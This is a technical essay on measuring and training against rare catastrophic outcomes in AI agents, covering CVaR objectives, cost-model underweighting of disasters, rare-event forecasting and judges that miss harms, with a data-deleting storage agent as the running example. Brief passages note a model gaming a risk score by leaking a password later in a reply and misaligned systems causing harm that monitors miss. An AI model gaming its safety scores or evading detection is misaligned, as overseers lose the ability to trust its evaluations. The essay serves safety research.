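The normality assumption fails for rare catastrophes even if the cost model is perfect. Suppose a developer tests direct deletion on 4,000 jobs, with a limit of 5 units on the average cost per job, and ordinary jobs have a cost of zero. The test has a 92% chance of containing no destroyed records. The measured average and standard deviation are then both zero, and the agent passes, although its true average cost is 20 units. A test designed to approve an unsafe agent at most 10% of the time would approve this one 92% of the time.

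Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only a known range of costs. If costs can run from 0 to 1,000,000, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 46 billion jobs without a loss to show with 90% confidence that the average cost is below 5. The calculation behind the rule of three would require about 460,000.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

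First-order stochastic dominance is a stricter standard than a lower average. One policy's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if, for every threshold $t$, its chance of exceeding $t$ is no higher:

$$P(C_{\text{new}} > t) \le P(C_{\text{ref}} > t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

A policy that meets this standard has an average cost and a CVaR no higher than the other policy's, whatever share of worst outcomes the developer chooses for the CVaR. But the standard can't rank many pairs of policies. For example, agent A exceeds a cost of 5 more often than agent C but exceeds a cost of 500 less often.

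Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore relax the standard in a method called RAD. They require the new policy to improve on a reference policy by at least $\kappa$, measured as

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)^+ dq \ge \kappa .$$

The weight $w(q)$ determines how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights count every part the same, while the CVaR version counts only the worst 10%.

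The formula adds up improvements but ignores deteriorations. Suppose the reference agent has a cost of 12 in every job, and the new agent has a cost of 0 in 99 jobs out of 100 and 5,000 in the other. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.99 × 12 ≈ 11.9, which passes the paper's requirement of 10. The CVaR version gives 10.8 and also passes, although CVaR at 10% has risen from 12 to 500. Chittepu and colleagues say that the guarantee holds fully only if no part of the distribution gets worse, and that deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training. This guarantee, like that of HC-RLHF, applies to learned costs.

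The model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on safety comparisons. The cost model itself classified answers to ordinary test prompts as safe or unsafe. A separate language model compared answers to prompts from HarmBench, a set designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Training objective | Safe answers, by learned cost | Less harmful than *Safe RLHF* on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
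| *Safe RLHF* (average cost) | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, weights rising towards the worst outcomes | 96% | 30% | 21% |

The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Emphasising bad outcomes seems to have helped, but the difference for the CVaR version is smaller than the variation between training runs. That version also had a higher average learned cost than *Safe RLHF*, as one might expect, because it ignores the best 90% of outcomes.

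### Preference games and the most severe harms

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies risk measures to a different kind of training, in which a policy is trained to write answers that a judge prefers to those of a copy of itself. Ordinary training maximises the policy's average chance of winning, while the risk-sensitive version gives more weight to the opposing answers against which the policy does worst. The tail therefore consists of strong competing answers, which need not involve severe harm.

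The researchers used prompts from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the dataset with three severity levels. A policy won a comparison only if a language model preferred its answer and a learned cost model scored it as safer. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate changed, relative to ordinary training, on the worst quarter of 100 prompts in each group. Entropic risk is the exponential formula that Hahami and colleagues derived from an imagined adversary.

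| Risk measure in training | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Most severe harms | Mild harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 25% | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR at 12.5% | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Entropic, stronger setting | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |

Training with CVaR made almost no difference on the most severe harms. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that explicit safety violations already give a clear training signal, which would leave CVaR less to improve. The entropic version improved every group, but each figure comes from only 25 prompts. Win rates also don't measure how bad the losing answers are.

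Their theorems show that training approaches the equilibrium of the game and that limited data is enough to estimate it. The judge's preferences define that game, so these guarantees do not cover true harm either.

### A risk level chosen after training

The right share for CVaR depends on the application, and training a separate policy for each share takes a lot of compute. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that takes the share as an input. The share varies between 10% and 90% during training, and a small extra network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and share. A user can then make the finished policy more or less cautious by changing the share.

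The table gives results on safety prompts for a very small model, with 70 million parameters. The scores are negated learned costs, so higher is safer.

| Policy | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate policy for each share | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

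The adjustable policy nearly matched the separate ones at shares it had not trained on. An independent language model used as a safety judge rated the separate policies slightly higher, but it also rated the adjustable one far safer than the untrained model. The theory shows that training converges and that a policy that does well at the trained shares will do nearly as well between them, again as measured by learned scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are imperfect proxies and recommend human evaluation.

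Their objective still averages over prompts, after computing CVaR over the possible answers to each one. Suppose one folder in 50,000 holds the only copy of the customer records, and deleting it always destroys them. CVaR is 1,000,000 for that folder and 0 for the others, so the average is only 20. Pooling all jobs and averaging the worst 1% would give 2,000.

### When the learned cost ranks the disaster too low

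All these methods depend on the order and size of the scores they receive. Suppose an agent deletes data directly in 100,000 storage jobs. Two jobs end in disaster by destroying customer records, and another 2,000 end in routine failures, such as an unreadable report. The learned cost is 3 for a disaster, 4 for a routine failure and 0 for everything else. The true loss is 1,000,000 for a disaster and 4 for a routine failure.

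The worst 1% of jobs by learned cost are 1,000 routine failures, so CVaR at 1% is 4. It would still be 4 if the agent had avoided both disasters by archiving. With the true losses, the two disasters are among the worst 1,000 jobs and add 2,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2,000 units to CVaR.

| Measure | Increase due to the disasters, learned cost | Increase due to the disasters, true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.00006 | 20 |
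| CVaR at 10% | 0.0006 | 200 |
| CVaR at 1% | 0 | 2,000 |

A smaller share makes the measure more sensitive to disasters that the cost model scores correctly, but here it completely excludes those scored too low. The other methods fail on the same scores. If an agent changed its behaviour so that two routine failures became two disasters, its learned costs would be stochastically smaller, and a dominance constraint would count the change as an improvement. A high-confidence test would also approve the agent, and more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

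Tail objectives can make up for some understatement of a disaster's cost if the disaster still ranks above common failures. Suppose an agent deletes directly whenever the saving of 5 units exceeds the increase in CVaR at 1%. It will archive instead if the learned cost of a disaster is at least about 2,500, whereas an agent that uses the average will archive only if that cost is at least 250,000. The first agent can therefore tolerate an understatement by a factor of almost 400, instead of 4. But the compressed scores that come from comparisons are far below 2,500. At the score of 6.9 in the earlier example, the two disasters would add only about 0.006 to the CVaR.

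The cost model must also score individual outcomes. If it instead gives every direct deletion the correct expected loss of 20 units, the scores have no tail, and their CVaR and average are both 20.

These objectives can therefore correct the effects of averaging when the costs are roughly right. They can't account for a harm the cost model omits or recover magnitudes missing from the training data, so developers first need better information about severity from elicited cases, incident records or explicit prices.

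### The price in helpfulness and data

Giving bad outcomes more weight can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a deletion has a one in 50,000 chance of losing 10,000 units. The expected loss is only 0.2 units, but the deletion raises CVaR at 1% by about 20, so an agent minimizing CVaR would avoid it even if it saved 5 units.

Experiments have given different results on how much this reduces helpfulness. A learned reward model rated the CVaR version of RAD less helpful than *Safe RLHF*, but rated several milder weightings about as helpful. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF more helpful than *Safe RLHF* on 55% of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30%. Horwitz and colleagues found no significant drop in how often the judge preferred their risk-sensitive policies. These tests used ordinary chatbot prompts and fairly wide tails, so they don't show how much protecting against a one-in-50,000 event would reduce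 helpfulness.

There is also no accepted rule for choosing the share. Liu and colleagues note that studies in the energy sector often use values between 1% and 10%. Even 1% is 500 times the probability of the storage disaster.

Training on a smaller share of the worst outcomes takes much more data. In a batch of 100 storage jobs, the worst 1% is a single job, and about 499 of every 500 batches contain no disaster, so the agent learns nothing about disasters from them. The remaining batch gives an estimated CVaR of 1,000,000, 500 times the true figure of about 2,000. In the theory of Horwitz and colleagues, the amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the share. Going from 10% to 1% multiplies it by 100, and going from 10% to one in 50,000 multiplies it by 25 million. This is an upper bound, so the actual requirement may be lower. Extreme-value forecasts,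 which extrapolate from milder failures, may need less data, but they also depend on the scores.

If one simulated storage job in 50 destroys the records, a batch of 100 contains two disasters on average. Developers can reduce this shortage by adding dangerous cases to each batch and reweighting them to match their real frequency, as they can with elicited cases. The formula that Chaudhary and colleagues build on includes such a correction, called importance sampling.

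## Testing whether a cost model gives rare catastrophes enough weight

None of these remedies helps if the cost model's scores are far from the true losses, so developers need to measure both the score the model gives a catastrophe when shown one and how often a policy trained on its scores causes one. They need both measurements because an agent can misjudge the probability of a catastrophe even if its cost model scores catastrophes correctly, and an approval step can prevent catastrophes even if the model scores them near zero.

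### Why average accuracy reveals neither

Developers usually judge a cost model by the share of comparisons it orders correctly. Suppose a test has 10,000 comparisons, ten of which involve a catastrophe, and two models each get 90% of the ordinary comparisons right. If one model also gets all ten catastrophe comparisons right and the other gets them all wrong, they score 90.01% and 89.91%. Chance alone shifts a score on a test of this size by about 0.3 percentage points, so the model that gets every catastrophe comparison wrong could easily score higher.

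Reporting results for the ten catastrophes separately would reveal the second model's errors on them, but it would not show whether the first model's scores are the right size, because a score of 6.9 for destroyed records counts as correct whenever the other log in the pair scores lower.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how often catastrophes happen, because the comparisons test the cost model, not the policy trained on it. *AURA-Eval* and *AgentAbstain* test how agents act, but in tasks designed to be risky, so their failure rates don't apply to routine jobs.

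### Matched cases that differ only in severity

A developer could test the price directly:

1. Write several versions of one storage log that differ only in what the job lost, including a version in which it lost nothing.
2. Ask people who know what the data are worth, and who did not supply the training feedback, to estimate each loss.
3. Score every version with the cost model and subtract the score of the version with no loss, since the zero point is arbitrary.
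4. Compare the ratios between the scores with the ratios between the estimated losses.

The set should also include an ordinary benefit, such as a job that finishes faster, because the agent weighs losses against benefits. The table applies the test to the Bradley-Terry scores from the earlier example. The last two columns show each difference as a multiple of the benefit of the faster job.

| Difference between the logs | True value | Score gap | True ratio | Score ratio |
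|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job is faster | 5 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporary files lost | 10 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| A week's drafts lost | 1,000 | 4.6 | 200 | 2.1 |
| Customer records lost | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 200,000 | 3.1 |

The storage agent will archive only if the score ratio for customer records is at least 50,000. This cost model orders the losses correctly, or ties them with the benefit, but its ratio is too low by a factor of about 16,000. The experts' estimates don't have to be precise to reveal this error, because the model would clearly fail even if they disagreed by a factor of ten.

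A cost model could pass the test by reacting to the words "customer records", so the set also needs logs in which the records are mentioned but remain intact. The logs should describe finished outcomes, because a score for a plan also reflects how likely the loss is. A pass would show only that the model can score a loss described explicitly in the log. To test whether it can detect a hidden loss, the developer would need versions in which the records sit in a folder with a nondescript name and only the backup list shows that no copy exists.

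### UtilityBench

The closest published work, *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), assigns severities to language models' mistakes rather than to outcomes scored by a cost model. It collects 15,000 questions and estimates how harmful a wrong answer to each would be. Half of the questions have a checkable answer, and half call for a refusal because, for example, they leave out necessary information.

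They used best-worst scaling, in which a judge sees four questions and picks the ones where a wrong answer would have the greatest and the least consequences. The judges were language models from several companies, which were told to imagine an ordinary adult relying on the wrong answer. A Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into a score $\eta_i$ for each question, and the cost of a wrong answer is

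$$L_i = 2\exp(\eta_i - \text{median}\,\eta).$$

The costs run from about 0.07 to 105. Lei and colleagues set the median at 2, which makes a typical mistake twice as bad as a correct answer is good. In a check on 1,500 questions, 25 people made the same kind of choices, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking.

That correlation supports the order of the costs but not their ratios. The costs are Bradley-Terry scores, so their ratios reflect how consistently the judges agreed. The matched-severity test would therefore need losses that people estimated directly.

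The benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer or a proper refusal, subtracts $L_i$ for a wrong answer, and subtracts 2 for an unnecessary refusal. The final utility score ranges from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The full version also rewards a model for assigning higher confidence to its better answers, but the main comparison of 20 models used only whether each model answered or refused.

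| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Proper refusals | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions but ranked 14th in utility, while Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first in utility with much lower accuracy. Refusals explain part of this gap, since half the questions called for one. Severity seems to matter too, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini in subjects where mistakes have mild consequences but lost more in subjects where they have severe ones.

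Telling models to consider the risk before answering raised one model's utility score from 0.61 to 0.75 but left two others almost unchanged.

The range of costs is still far short of catastrophe. Lei and colleagues show that a model should answer when its chance of being wrong is at most

$$\frac{1 + C_R}{1 + L_i},$$

where $C_R$ is the cost of an unnecessary refusal, here 2. For the costliest question, this limit is 2.8%. A risk of one in 50,000 would therefore never change the right decision on this benchmark. For a loss 200,000 times as large as the benefit, as in the storage example, the limit would be about one in 67,000.

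### Forecasting the worst cases from a small test

Measuring how often disasters happen by counting them takes too many jobs. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 600,000 storage jobs without a disaster to justify direct deletion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from cases in which a model came close to failing.

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request. The *elicitation probability* $p$ of a request is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A storage agent might delete a folder without checking for another copy in 1% of attempts at one job and 0.001% of attempts at another. These probabilities are informative even if no attempt in the test went wrong.

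The method converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores, the share $S$ of requests above a given score often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in $n$ exceeds is the one at which $S = 1/n$, so

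$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 storage jobs, one job in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. A line through these two points has $a \approx -5.7$ and $b \approx -15.6$. It predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 jobs will have a probability of about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, mostly by checking whether the models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for up to 90,000 requests in most tests and up to 500,000 in one. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

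| Forecast | Error | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability (1,000 test requests) | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure (1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They are too imprecise for the storage agent, whose best choice changes if the estimated chance of disaster is too low by a factor of four. The method may still be useful as an early warning, though it assumes that the test requests resemble those in actual use.

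### Training agents whose worst cases are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that these forecasts were consistently too low in one setting. They measured the probability that a model's response to a real user request marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested.

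One cause of such errors is a rare kind of request that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one storage job in 10,000 involves an obscurely named folder that the agent always deletes. A test of 1,000 jobs has a 90% chance of including no such jobs, while 100,000 jobs after deployment would include about ten. If the test misses them, the line is fitted only to ordinary jobs, and no fitting method can recover information that those jobs don't contain.

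Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for actual use. They forecast the highest risk scores in the larger set from the smaller one and train the model to reduce the forecast error. The model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, so their main version blocks the part of each update that would raise a task's risk score.

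In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for higher reward. A gentler version reduced the error on the toxic requests by a factor of 3.2.

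The method needs risk scores for a large set of training tasks that includes the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training on a risk score can make it a worse measure, because a model may lower the score without becoming safer. Their password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

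### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Other methods estimate how often a rare output occurs without extrapolating from near misses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches.

Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution $q$ in which the event is more common than in the real distribution $p$, then corrects for the difference:

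$$P(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 direct deletions and makes half of them involve a folder with no other copy, instead of the usual 2%. About five will destroy customer records. Each counts as $0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04$ of a disaster, so the estimated probability is $5 \times 0.04 / 10{,}000$, or one in 50,000. An ordinary sample of the same size would probably contain no disasters.

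Activation extrapolation records a network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event, without searching for examples of it. The best version splits each input's values into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs, so $n$ inputs yield $n^2$ artificial cases.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the probability that a model would output a particular word or word fragment. The true probabilities, which they found with about 4 billion runs of the model, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was given about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation, whose best version clearly beat ordinary sampling.

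*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that this comparison adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero because it found no examples of them. The best activation method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

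Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. It did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older activation method did better when underestimates counted much more, because its estimates were usually too high. A developer may prefer overestimates for a catastrophe, although they also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Parulekar and Liu describe such estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees of safety.

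Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They estimated the probability that a model's answer to a given request is harmful by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

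Harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test of the storage agent would therefore have to include many ways of asking it to free up space.

### A blind cost model certifies itself

All these frequency estimates need a way to recognise the event. Wu and Hilton could check for a particular word. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used a standard readability formula to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. There is no such formula for harm, so Angell and colleagues use a language model as the judge. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could cause harm that goes undetected.

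Let $p$ be the true probability of a catastrophe, $m$ the chance that the judge recognises one, and $f$ the chance that it raises a false alarm about a harmless case. Even a perfect estimation method then gives

$$\hat p = m\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

The table shows the results for direct deletion, which destroys customer records once in 50,000 jobs.

| Judge | $m$ | $f$ | Estimated frequency | Expected loss per job |
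|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Recognises few disasters | 5% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Blind to this harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, with some false alarms | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 980 | 1,018 |

The blind judge in this table is a cost model that learned nothing about destroyed records. If a developer trains an agent on its scores and then uses the same scores to count the agent's disasters, the count is zero. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues would extrapolate from scores that ignore the harm, and importance sampling would produce disasters that the model scores as harmless. A second model trained on the same feedback would probably miss the same disasters.

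False alarms are easier to correct than missed disasters. In the last row, the judge flags about one job in 980, so people could recheck every flagged log. Nobody would have a reason to recheck the logs of disasters the judge missed.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a judge, called a "catastrophe detector", that has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe and that a useful AI system would almost never set off. The researchers say they don't currently know how to build one.

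They also argue that the detector need not be perfect, since a good estimation method could account for a danger that the detector catches only occasionally. A developer who knew that the detector caught 5% of disasters could correct for the ones it missed, as with a known labelling rate, but could not do so if it caught none.

The judge therefore needs information that the cost model did not have. For the storage agent, a program could compare the files before and after each simulated job and check whether a copy of every deleted file still exists elsewhere. This would detect the loss of a file's only copy even if no reviewer had ever mentioned such a loss, though people would still have to decide how much the file was worth.

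Developers can also measure $m$ by adding records of known disasters to the test logs. If the judge flags all 60 of 60 added cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 5%. This result does not apply to kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.
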